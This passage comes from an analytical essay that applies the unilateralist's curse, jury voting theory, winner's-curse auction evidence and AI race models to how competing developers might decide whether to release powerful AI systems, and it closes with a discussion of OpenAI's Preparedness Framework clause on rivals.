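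Raising the standard of proof makes harmful steps less likely but makes missing good ones more likely. If a harmful step loses twice as much as a good one gains, a developer should act only when the step has at least a two-thirds chance of being good. With 15 developers, this standard lowers the chance of taking a harmful step from 43 to 19 percent but raises the chance of missing a good one from 18 to 52 percent. If the harm is more than three times the gain, no developer should act on a signal that is only 75 percent accurate, even if it is the only one able to act.

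*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) disputes the conclusion about juries by adding communication and mistrials to the model. It identifies conditions under which jurors do best to vote on their own evidence and unanimity outperforms every other voting rule. Communication can help because jurors who have pooled their evidence learn nothing more from supposing that the others disagree. Developers could also talk to one another, though rivals have reasons to keep their evidence secret. A mistrial is harder to reproduce, because a lone holdout on a jury may cause a new trial instead of an acquittal, while a developer that grants irrevocable authority can't revisit the decision.

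### How people and companies behave

Ordinary people can follow at least some of this logic. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six volunteers made jury-like decisions, sometimes under majority rule and sometimes under a rule requiring unanimity to convict. Under unanimity, many voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. The theory explained individual votes well but predicted the groups' decisions less accurately. That gap matters for developers because the group's result determines whether someone takes a harmful step.

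Results from laboratory auctions are more mixed. Oil & Gas Journal's *How to Estimate Worth of Minor Value Oil, Gas Producing Properties* quotes a study in which bidding came closer to the theoretical equilibrium than to the winner's curse. But the curse returned when the number of bidders rose to six or seven. They tended to raise their bids as competition increased, although the theory implied they shouldn't. According to the encyclopedia entry *Winner's Curse*, experienced industry executives in laboratory auctions have suffered from the curse as much as students.

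The evidence from real oil auctions is more encouraging. The survey *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* explains that Capen and his coauthors claimed companies had earned unexpectedly low returns on offshore leases, and that economists have often argued about whether the curse exists. *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) examined 1,260 tracts off Texas and Louisiana that attracted bids between 1954 and 1970. Companies could survey these tracts before bidding but couldn't drill test wells. The paper estimated each tract's value from its later production, up to 1991.

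They measured the curse by comparing all the tracts that received a bid of a given size with the tracts won by a bid of that size. Winning lowered a tract's expected value by an average of $2.73 million in 1982 dollars where six or fewer large bidders were interested, and by $6.13 million where seven or more were. A company that ignored this would have seriously overestimated the value of the tracts it won.

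Most of the large companies seem to have allowed for the bad news in winning. They bid about a third of what a tract was worth on average when they won it, and their average profits were about the same however many rivals were interested. Hendricks and colleagues rejected a model in which companies ignored this bad news. But Texaco's bids exceeded even the average value of all the tracts it bid on, whether or not it won them. Companies making high bids also seemed to overestimate what tracts were worth where there was less competition.

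Oil prices rose sharply after 1973. If this led companies to extract more oil, the production records would overstate what bidders could have expected, which could make their bids seem more heavily shaded than they were. Even so, the main finding is hard to explain if companies simply trusted their own estimates.

Oil companies also had advantages that AI developers lack. They bid for hundreds of tracts, saw their rivals' bids after each sale, and learned from drilling whether a tract contained oil, so a company that kept overpaying could notice and adjust. Executives did poorly in laboratory auctions, which may mean that such habits don't carry over easily to unfamiliar problems. Deciding whether to grant irrevocable authority would be an unfamiliar problem for a developer, so it has little reason to assume it would make the right correction by instinct.

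### What a rival's inaction reveals

A rival may be waiting only because it has no system to release. In that case, its inaction is not evidence about whether the step is good, and a developer that treated it as a deliberate refusal would be too cautious.

Hendricks and colleagues had the same difficulty with companies that didn't bid on a tract. Such a company might have studied the tract closely and decided against it, or it might never have paid for a detailed survey. The records didn't distinguish between the two, so Hendricks and colleagues left the missing bids out of their main test. Using them would have required a model the researchers didn't trust.

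The jury model shows how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose a developer with a favourable signal has four rivals. Each rival would act if it had both a system and a favourable signal, and whether it has a system is unrelated to whether the step is good.

| Chance that each rival is able to act | Chance that the step is good if all four wait |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 50% | 44% |
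| 90% | 8% |
| 100% | 4% |

A developer can almost ignore its rivals if they are very unlikely to be able to act. But once each rival has more than about a 43 percent chance of being able to act, the developer's evidence no longer favours action. The objection is therefore strong for a developer with a long lead but weak for one in a close race.

A rival that has no system today may still get one while the first developer waits. The first developer's decision then makes a lasting difference only if the rival would choose to wait once it could act. So the first developer should still suppose that the rival would judge against acting, even though the rival has not yet made a judgment.

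Waiting for the rival to catch up may also let the developer see what the rival decides instead of having to guess. The danger is that the rival will act wrongly, or that the first developer will launch early to prevent this. But launching early for that reason depends on believing that it matters who acts, and the argument from the decisive case assumes that it doesn't. A developer that believes its own system is much safer than its rival's has to compare the two systems as well as ask what it can infer from the rival's inaction.

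Even a rival that is able to act may hold back for other reasons, such as fear of lawsuits or different values. It may also be making its own allowance for the curse. *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse* (Hendricks, Porter and Tan, 2003) points out that fear of overpaying can stop companies from bidding at all. The more cautious rivals are, the less a developer can infer from their inaction. In the earlier example with five developers, a rival using a threshold of zero would wait 84 percent of the time if V* were −1 and 16 percent if it were +1. With a threshold of 1.13, it would wait 98 percent of the time in the first case and 55 percent in the second.

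The reason a rival lacks a system matters too. A company that gave up its project because it thought the step would be harmful has provided evidence about readiness, though that evidence may be several years old, while a company that couldn't buy enough chips has provided none. Counting the first company as merely unable to compete would discard its judgment.

A developer can often learn more by finding out why a rival hasn't acted than by refining its own calculation. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it said publicly where the model had fallen short. A rival with a similar model could check for the same failings, which it could not have known to do if OpenAI had given no reasons.

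## Votes, averages and vetoes

A developer that knows what its rivals think still has to decide whether to follow them. Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity for cases in which any one of several actors, all concerned for the common good, can take or block a step for everyone. Under this principle, each actor should become less likely to take or block the step alone. The reduction should be just large enough that, if every actor made it, the curse would no longer cause the group to act too often or too rarely.

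The principle sets a target but doesn't specify a method. A developer might move its estimate toward those of the others. Or it might take the approach that Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought", keeping its own estimate but letting the group decide what it does.

### Deferring in belief

Developers that shared all their test results and reasoning might arrive at the same estimate, and then none would be more optimistic than the rest. Sandberg (2012) defended such pooling in *Unilateralist*, a message to a mailing list. A perfectly rational agent does at least as well with new information as without it, because it can ignore whatever is useless.

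In theory, developers needn't even share their evidence. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people with the same prior can't end up with different probabilities for an event if those probabilities are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted on the economics site Econlib (2015), explain the result by calling another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

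Two developers again have independent errors and share a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One estimates +1.2 and the other −0.6. Shrinkage halves these to +0.6 and −0.3, so the first developer favours acting and the second favours waiting. If each announces its corrected value, the other can double it to recover the original estimate. Both then have the same prior and the same two estimates, so both arrive at a corrected value of +0.2.

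The agreement depends on the shared prior. If the second developer's prior mean were −2, the first developer would estimate V* at +0.2 and the second at about −0.5, even after they had shared all their evidence. Priors for irrevocable authority are especially likely to differ because it has no precedent.

The announcements must also be honest, and each developer must know that they are. But a company has reason to overstate its confidence if it wants to launch, or its doubts if it wants its rivals to hold back. Sandberg accepted that the theory works less well in practice, and Bostrom and colleagues observe that people often still disagree after thorough briefings and long discussion.

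Sometimes people disagree about whether to share the evidence at all. In 1979 the *Progressive* magazine published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. Its staff believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Until then, probably only four governments had known the mechanism, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Developers could share most safety results without this problem, but perhaps not a detailed account of how to make a system do something dangerous.

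### Deferring only in action

Developers who can't agree on V* can still agree on who decides. Bostrom and colleagues start with a deliberately arbitrary rule: the tallest person able to take the step decides by her own estimate, and everyone else abstains. This removes the group's bias toward acting, because height is unrelated to optimism. With five developers and a V* of −1, the rule cuts the chance of a wrong step from 58 to 16 percent.

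Nobody is likely to accept such a rule, and it exposes the group to one person's mistakes. Giving the decision to the most advanced developer would look less arbitrary, but it could bring back some of the bias. If optimism about the technology helped that developer get ahead, its lead is related to its estimate.

Bostrom and colleagues offer three more practical norms. One is to obey existing laws and customs where general obedience would remove the curse. Customs can work without legal force. For example, after two studies in the early 2000s that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that could be misused. But if national laws differ, the same problem arises between countries, because the country that judges the step most favorably is the most likely to allow it.

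For AI, the institutions are still forming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of experts from May and June 2026. The median expert gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had already released both, so the order came after the decision that matters for readiness, which is whether to release.

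Where no suitable institution exists, the actors can create their own procedure. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that they promote a majority vote among those able to take the step, and then abide by the result. In their example of such a procedure, a large group of American microbiologists used consensus instead of a vote. They agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

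Actors can follow the last norm without communicating. Each actor imagines a majority vote and takes the step if and only if it expects the vote to pass. Read literally, the norm requires a developer to act even when it thinks the step is harmful, as long as it expects most of the others to approve.

A developer that imagines a vote may have little to go on except its own estimate. With a prior centred on zero, any positive estimate is some evidence that the other estimates are positive too. A developer that favours acting will then always expect a majority to agree, so imagining a vote won't restrain it. Bostrom and colleagues recognize that this norm works only partially when people overestimate how widely others share their views. The norm helps most if developers have said publicly what they think.

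### Comparing the rules

The next table compares the rules for five developers. Each approves the step if its own estimate is above zero, and the errors are independent except in the last column. The figures are calculated from these assumptions, not taken from Bostrom and colleagues, who plot average payoffs for several of the same rules.

| Rule | Acts when V* = −1 | Acts when V* = +1 | Acts when V* = −1, errors correlated at 0.5 |
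|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 58% | 99.99% | 41% |
| One fixed decider | 16% | 84% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Average of the estimates above zero | 1.3% | 98.7% | 9.8% |
| Four of five must approve | 0.3% | 82% | 4.7% |
| Unanimity | 0.01% | 42% | 1.5% |

With independent errors, a majority vote makes both kinds of mistake far less often than a fixed decider. For a majority to approve a harmful step, at least three developers must make a large error in the same direction. Averaging does slightly better than voting because it uses the size of each estimate as well as its sign. If three developers estimate +0.2 and two estimate −3, a majority approves the step, but the average is about −1.1.

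A majority vote does better than a plain average when some estimates are unreliable. Suppose the error in one of the five developers' estimates has a standard deviation of three units instead of one. When V* is −1, the plain average wrongly approves the step about 8 percent of the time and a majority vote about 5 percent. If the group knows which estimate is noisy, it can cut the average's error rate to about 2 percent by giving that estimate less weight.

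Votes are also harder to manipulate than averages. In the earlier example, the five estimates were −2.5, −1.5, −1, −0.5 and +0.5. If the most optimistic developer reported +6 instead of +0.5, the average would rise from −1 to +0.1 and the group would act, but a vote would still go four to one against.

An average of several estimates can still need shrinking toward the prior. With a prior mean of −1 and a prior standard deviation of 1, the action threshold for a single estimate with an error variance of 1 is 1. Averaging five independent estimates cuts the error variance to 0.2, which lowers the threshold to 0.2. Pooling evidence therefore makes the choice of prior matter much less, which helps considerably when developers can't agree on one.

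Correlated errors remove much of the advantage of averaging. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of five estimates is about as accurate as the average of fewer than two independent ones, and it wrongly approves the step 9.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent when errors are independent. Adding developers would help very little. Even with an unlimited number, the average would be wrong about 8 percent of the time, because the estimates share part of their error.

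A developer that loses the vote may still have reason to follow a decision it believes is mistaken. In their 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues draw a parallel with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority, which holds that people normally have reason to obey an authority when doing so would make them follow their own reasons better than relying on their own judgment would. In the example with independent errors, a developer is wrong 16 percent of the time if it trusts itself and 3.1 percent of the time if it follows the majority. The argument is weaker for a developer that has much better evidence than the others, but every developer is tempted to think its own evidence is much better.

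### Vetoes and the spoiler case

If five developers must all approve a step, a harmful one almost never passes, but the group rejects a good one 58 percent of the time. If any one developer may act alone, a harmful step goes ahead the same 58 percent of the time. The lowest of five estimates averages 1.16 units below the truth, so the most pessimistic developer's estimate of a step worth +1 is slightly negative on average.

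This is the spoiler case, in which any one actor can block a step that needs everyone's consent. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with the Norse myth of Baldr. The ruler of the underworld promised to release the god if every object in the world would weep for him. Everything wept except one giantess, so Baldr remained in the underworld.

They also cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions. Some vetoes reflect national interest and others may reflect honest disagreement about the common good, and outsiders can't easily tell them apart. When the United States vetoed a 2011 resolution condemning Israeli settlements, it argued that the resolution would hinder peace talks.

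A joint pause in AI development has the same structure. It holds only if every developer that could launch takes part, so any one of them can end it by launching alone. The group errs toward whichever outcome, launching or waiting, a single member can bring about.

A veto might still be justified for a step that nobody can undo. Suppose a step is equally likely beforehand to be good or harmful. Among the three voting rules in the table, a simple majority is best if a harmful step loses less than about 5 times what a good one gains. Requiring four of the five to approve is best between about 5 and 150 times, and unanimity is best only above about 150 times. These limits assume that the voters' errors are independent. If the errors are correlated, agreement is weaker evidence, which strengthens the case for a demanding rule.

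A group can also be cautious without giving anyone a veto if it requires the average estimate to exceed a margin. With a margin of 0.5, it would take a harmful step about 0.04 percent of the time and a good one about 87 percent of the time. Both rates are better than under the four-of-five rule, but this method relies on developers reporting their estimates honestly.

Blocking a good step does less damage if the group can vote again. With fresh, independent estimates every year, a step worth +1 would have about an 81 percent chance of winning unanimous approval at least once in three years. But harmful proposals can also return. Under simple majority rule, a step worth −1 would have about a 9 percent chance of being approved at least once in three annual votes, so a group needs a rule about how much new evidence justifies another vote.

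### Mavericks and whistleblowers

In 2013, Bostrom and colleagues admitted that the principle of conformity seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, an implication they found embarrassing. But they noted that Galileo may not fit the model, since it is unclear whether many others could have done what he did, or whether everyone involved cared only about the common good.

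One reply from Bostrom and colleagues is that the curse may have usefully offset too much deference. If people still defer too much, removing the curse alone could make matters worse. They think the pressure to conform has probably weakened in science, where careers now depend on being original and first. AI companies in a close race are unlikely to defer too much, because they have commercial reasons to act.

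Their other reply is that the mavericks may have been lucky. The outcomes may all have depended on whether science and invention would turn out well for humanity. If so, history contains something closer to one large successful bet than to many separate ones, which makes centuries of luck less implausible. A single success is weak evidence that the next bet will succeed, particularly if the technology differs from what came before.

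David Hornbein's *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* (2020) also objects to how people use the argument. Hornbein thinks that where great caution is needed, as with weapons technology, people already understand the dangers, and well-meaning lone actors are at most a small part of the problem. On this view, anyone who wants to stop a project should argue from specific harms instead of a general suspicion of acting alone.

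This is good advice when the harms are clear enough to argue about. It helps less with a readiness judgment, where competent people may study the same system and still disagree about how dangerous it is. The principle is also about how a group should decide when its members' estimates differ, not about whether a particular step is harmful.

Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers is a harder case. The papers were secret documents that revealed how badly the war in Vietnam was going for the United States. Most people with access to them presumably thought that leaking them would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people and followed the result, he would not have leaked them.

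Bostrom and colleagues reply that the imagined vote could include more people, and that many outsiders might have wanted the papers published. A commenter on Hornbein's essay argues instead that the people who kept the secret had taken part in what the papers revealed, so their silence was poor evidence about the common good.

Speaking about an AI system is different from releasing it. An employee who reveals that a system failed its safety tests gives every developer better evidence, and normally does nothing the others can't reverse. Another commenter on the essay recommends that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", forming their own views but combining many views before an important action. A group that punished dissent would lose the independent judgment that makes its votes accurate.

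### When the whole group is wrong

A commenter on the essay imagines a population in which 90 percent follow one religion and take their opinion on some topic from the same guru. In a simple count, a large majority holds the guru's view, though only one person formed it. The other 10 percent follow many gurus who all reach the opposite conclusion, and those gurus' agreement may be better evidence. Developers that rely on the same tests are in a similar position to the 90 percent.

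Experts can err together when they forecast AI progress. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how well the best AI system would do on a set of very hard programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* gives the median expert's forecasts as 14 percent correct in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

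One benchmark is limited evidence, and a reader pointed out that this score came from solving 5 of 15 problems. But Todd (2026) found a broader pattern in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that the public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

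These forecasts show that a median can be far wrong when most forecasters make the same mistake, and adding more forecasters wouldn't have corrected the error. They don't show that experts are too cautious about readiness, because they concern what AI systems can do, not whether they are safe. A system that is more capable than expected may be more dangerous as well as more useful.

Todd's comparison also gives the maverick some support, since the most optimistic group came closest. But before the results came in, people deciding together had no sure way to tell a well-founded outlier from a lucky or self-interested one. An outlier who can explain their reasons gives the others something to check. If the step is reversible, the others can also let the outlier try it, but if it is irreversible, they would learn the result too late to use it.

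### Who should vote

Bostrom and colleagues usually describe a vote among those able to take the step. These actors are often easy to identify, but people who thought the step was a bad idea may have left the field long ago, and a vote among those who remain can't remove the resulting bias. In the earlier example of this selection, each remaining organization had a 39 percent chance of wrongly approving a step worth −1. A majority of five such organizations would approve it about 31 percent of the time, ten times as often as a majority of five organizations chosen at random.

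The vote could instead include everyone competent to judge. That would bring back informed sceptics who never built the technology, but somebody would have to define competence, and the definition could decide the result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5 percent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0 percent of the public, so a majority vote on that question would pass only among the experts.

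Experts expected more benefit from AI overall than the public did, but also a higher chance of serious harm. In the survey on major risks from AI, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median expert said 62 percent, and the median member of the public said 35 percent. Neither question was about whether a particular system is ready, so these surveys don't show which group would be more willing to approve one.

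A vote of everyone affected has a moral basis that doesn't depend on expertise. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case where two of the three actors able to take a step favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. Letting the two decide seems wrong even if they are well informed, and would seem worse if the three were companies that stood to profit. Bostrom and colleagues also worry that the principle of conformity could help already powerful groups act together, such as mafia bosses whose cartel would collapse if each followed his own judgment.

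The main difficulty with a wide vote is that most voters lack the evidence. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, a few experts know how to make HIV spread through the air, and they can't consult the public about publishing the method without revealing it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the experts imagine how people would vote if they understood the danger. This gives the experts a lot of freedom to find the answer they already favour.

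Estimating V* and deciding whose interests it should count are partly separate tasks, and different people could do them. Experts could estimate how likely a system is to cause a catastrophe and how much another year's work would reduce that risk. The public, or its representatives, could decide how much risk is acceptable and for what benefit. The experts' estimates would still influence the result, so the public would need some way to check them.

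There may also be reasons to exclude some of those able to act from the vote. Bostrom and colleagues describe five nations, four of which agree to follow a vote while the fifth wants to vote but will do as it likes regardless of the result. Excluding the fifth seems fair, because it would influence the others without giving up any freedom, and the threat of exclusion might persuade it to agree to follow the vote. But exclusion doesn't stop it from acting. If four developers act only when at least three of them approve, and a fifth follows its own estimate, a step worth −1 goes ahead about 17 percent of the time, compared with 3.1 percent when all five follow a majority vote.

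## Coordination among competing developers

A developer that ignores a group vote may believe the others are wrong. Or it may agree with them that launching is dangerous and do it anyway, because it would rather win the race than lose it. Either way the launch comes too soon, but the remedies differ. If every developer learned V*, the true value of acting now, honest mistakes would disappear, but the race could continue. Developers that agreed to share all the gains equally would have little reason to race, but the one that most overrated readiness could still launch first.

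### A race in which nobody is mistaken

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled the advantage of being first without any errors of judgment. Their model, which a journal published in 2016, has several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down:

score = capability − safety

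The team with the highest score builds its system first. Its safety level is the chance that the system works without causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity toward that rival, so a team with an enmity of 1 considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by some gap. To win, the runner-up must set its safety below the leader's by at least that gap. Its chance of success is then the leader's safety minus the gap. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − enmity) × the leader's safety. The two are equal when

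leader's safety = gap / enmity

In an example where every team knows the risk exactly, a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 give the leader a safety of 0.3, so a disaster is 70 percent likely. If the leader took any more care, the runner-up would gain by undercutting it. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety to 0.6.

The next table applies their formulas to capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2. The strongest possible team then leads the weakest by twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

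| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely, and so does having more teams, usually. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities ranging up to 5 instead of 2, the risk of disaster would be 3 percent with two teams and about 1 percent with five.

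Information about rivals' progress can make the race more dangerous, because teams that learn they are close together have the most to gain from cutting safety. But sharing information about how safe a system is reduces honest errors. Developers therefore have good reason to share evidence about failures and how to prevent them, and less reason to publish how near they are to the next system. In practice, it is hard to share only the safety evidence, since a detailed safety report on a new system also reveals that the system exists.

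An important limit of the model as a guide to readiness is that some team always builds the system, so the teams choose only how careful to be, not whether to wait.

### Why a larger catastrophe may not deter

Tan models the decision to launch, in a draft of May 2026. Two players can each launch a system that will either work or cause a catastrophe for both. In the version where the winner takes everything, their payoffs are

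launching first = safe chance × prize − risk × loss − cost of launching

letting the rival launch = −risk × loss

The loss from a catastrophe appears in both lines because the player that held back suffers it too. Subtracting one line from the other removes it:

advantage of launching first = safe chance × prize − cost of launching

Suppose the prize is worth 3, launching costs 1, and each player's system has a 20 percent risk of catastrophe.

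| Loss from a catastrophe | Launching first | Letting the rival launch | Advantage of launching first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.6 | −2 | 1.4 |
| 100 | −18.6 | −20 | 1.4 |

Both players would be better off if neither launched, which would give each a payoff of 0. Yet each prefers launching first to letting the other do so, even if the catastrophe were ten times worse.

Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". At a loss of 10, it runs from a prize of 1.25, where launching first begins to beat following, to 3.75, where launching becomes worthwhile in its own right. At a loss of 100, it runs from 1.25 to 26.25. Tan's formula for the width of this region has a sign error, but the conclusion holds because a larger loss raises the upper limit without changing the lower one.

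He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive as long as its enemy also refrains, so the threat of destruction only discourages striking. Larger arsenals therefore make each side more cautious. In Tan's race, a developer that holds back has no such protection.

That depends on the rival launching for certain. Suppose instead that the rival launches with probability r if the first player waits, and that nobody launches otherwise. Launching first is then better only if

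safe chance × prize − cost of launching > (1 − r) × risk × loss

The rival must be more than 30 percent likely to launch at a loss of 10, and more than 93 percent likely at a loss of 100. So a larger catastrophe does deter, except when the rival is almost certain to launch. Tan's result is the extreme case in which r is 1.

The saviour premium described earlier, which Tan calls the unilateralist's curse, does not depend on errors in anyone's estimates. It would arise even if one player really were safer and both knew it.

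### When restraint can be stable

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a more hopeful conclusion from a similar starting point. They model two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. If either accelerates, the model lowers both countries' payoffs to represent the added danger.

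If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, say 30 percent. Suppose finishing first is worth 10 and finishing second is worth 2. The table shows one country's average payoff.

| Situation | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
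| It accelerates alone | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 3.4 | −0.6 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 1 |

With a shared cost of 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and both end up with 5 instead of 6. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. With a shared cost of 5, a country that expects restraint from its rival does better by showing restraint too. Mutual restraint is then stable, provided that

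shared cost > (0.5 − chance of finishing first at the baseline) × (value of first − value of second)

Here the right-hand side is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6.

If finishing second were worth nothing, as Tan assumes, the right-hand side would rise only to 2, and a shared cost of 5 would still make restraint stable. The winner-takes-all assumption therefore makes cooperation harder but does not by itself rule it out. The two models differ in what each player expects of the other. If the rival is sure to accelerate, the shared cost also cancels in Abraham and colleagues' model, and accelerating is better by 1.6 whether the cost is 1 or 5. Tan defends his version by saying that it describes a race already under way, where a rival's acceleration is the default, while Abraham and colleagues' model describes the choice before the race begins.

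A country can do better by keeping to the baseline even if it isn't sure its rival will. With a shared cost of 5, it needs to think its rival is more than 32 percent likely to do so. With a shared cost of 16, the threshold is 10 percent. Greater danger therefore makes cooperation easier, as long as both countries recognize the danger. Abraham and colleagues stress that the countries also need ways to verify each other's restraint, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will always want to accelerate too.

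The two models therefore predict different effects from a "warning shot", a serious but survivable disaster. Tan expects it to change little unless governments respond by altering the players' payoffs. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, a warning shot could raise both countries' estimates of the shared cost from 1 to 5, which would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a situation where restraint can last.

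They also consider a race over many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries profit from ordinary AI in the meantime. In one version, each country keeps the same pace throughout. Suppose the shared cost is 1, so that accelerating brings a net gain of 0.6 when AGI arrives. Suppose also that careful development earns 0.2 more in every round before that. Restraint is then stable only while AGI has less than a 25 percent chance of arriving in the next round. Cooperation that rests on ordinary profits would break down as AGI came near, when it would matter most.

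RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* describes a harsher setting, where the countries sabotage each other in the basic equilibrium. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike make this setting even less stable. But here too, adding existential risks that accumulate to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the costs and benefits identically. If their assessments differ, an honest error can lead one of them to accelerate. Suppose the true shared cost exceeds the level needed for stable restraint by one standard deviation of the error in each country's estimate. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of two countries underestimates the cost enough to accelerate is 29 percent, as in the earlier table for the unilateralist's curse. The chance rises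 with the number of countries, because restraint depends on whichever country has the lowest estimate of the cost.

### "If we wait, someone less careful will act"

Developers often defend an early launch by pointing to a more reckless rival. This can be a sound argument. Suppose a developer's system has a 20 percent risk of catastrophe today, which another year's work would cut to 10 percent. A rival's system has a 30 percent risk, and whoever launches first prevents the other from launching. If r is the chance that the rival launches during the year, the risk from waiting is

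r × 30% + (1 − r) × 10%

This is more than 20 percent if r is above one half. A careful developer that was fairly sure of its rival's plans would then reduce the danger by going first.

If the rival's system also had a 20 percent risk, waiting would never be more dangerous than launching now. The argument also fails if launching first doesn't stop the rival. Suppose the rival is certain to launch within the year whatever the developer does, and the two systems can cause a catastrophe independently. The combined risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44 percent if the developer launches now, and 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37 percent if it finishes its year of work first. With these figures, waiting is safer however likely the rival is to launch. A developer that uses the argument therefore needs to explain how launching first would keep the rival's system from being used.

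A developer also has to be right that it is more careful than the others. If five developers each believe they are the safest, at least four are wrong. Honest error is enough to cause this mistake. Suppose all five are equally safe, and each compares itself with the average of the others, with an error that is as likely to favour it as not. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one developer thinks itself safer than average is about 97 percent. The developer whose error favours it most will think it has the strongest reason to launch.

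Here the race and the unilateralist's curse reinforce each other. Tan's saviour premium grows with the loss from a catastrophe, so higher stakes magnify the effect of any error a developer makes when comparing its own safety with its rival's. With a loss of 10, a launch cost of 1 and its own risk at 20 percent, a developer that thinks it is 10 percentage points safer than its rival would launch even for a prize worth nothing.

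A prediction that a rival will launch can help cause that launch. If five developers each plan to launch because they expect another to, each is right that a rival will launch, but all five might have waited if they could have trusted one another. A developer's argument that it should launch because a rival will deserves more weight when the developer can name the rival, give evidence that its launch is close, and let an outsider compare the two systems.

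### A developer's rule for responding to rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer creates or releases a system without comparable safeguards. The rule covers systems that could cause severe harm through biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI that improves itself. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the other developer has done this, and judge that lowering its requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

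Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it. The clause is stricter than the general argument about careless rivals, because OpenAI can invoke it only after a rival has acted, not on a prediction that one will.

The argument for following a rival's launch is stronger for some dangers than for others. If a rival's model will already help anyone attack a computer network, refusing the same help may prevent few attacks. But a system that might escape human control is no safer because a rival has already launched one. If two such systems each have an independent 20 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, the risk that at least one of them does is 36 percent.

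The clause also lets rivals partly determine a developer's standards. Suppose five developers had the same rule, and one released a system with much weaker safeguards than the rest. The other four could each weaken their safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than that developer's. The least careful developer may be the one that most underestimates the danger, so its mistake could lead all the others to lower their safeguards. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but it does little if each developer judges only its own small addition to a risk that the others have already raised.

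Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's chief executive or their appointee makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. The other developers have no say, although the decision might change the risks they face.

OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026. In August the company was rewriting it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used the framework's thresholds to rate Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to reach that level. The clause on rivals may change in the new version.

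### Sharing results and pausing together

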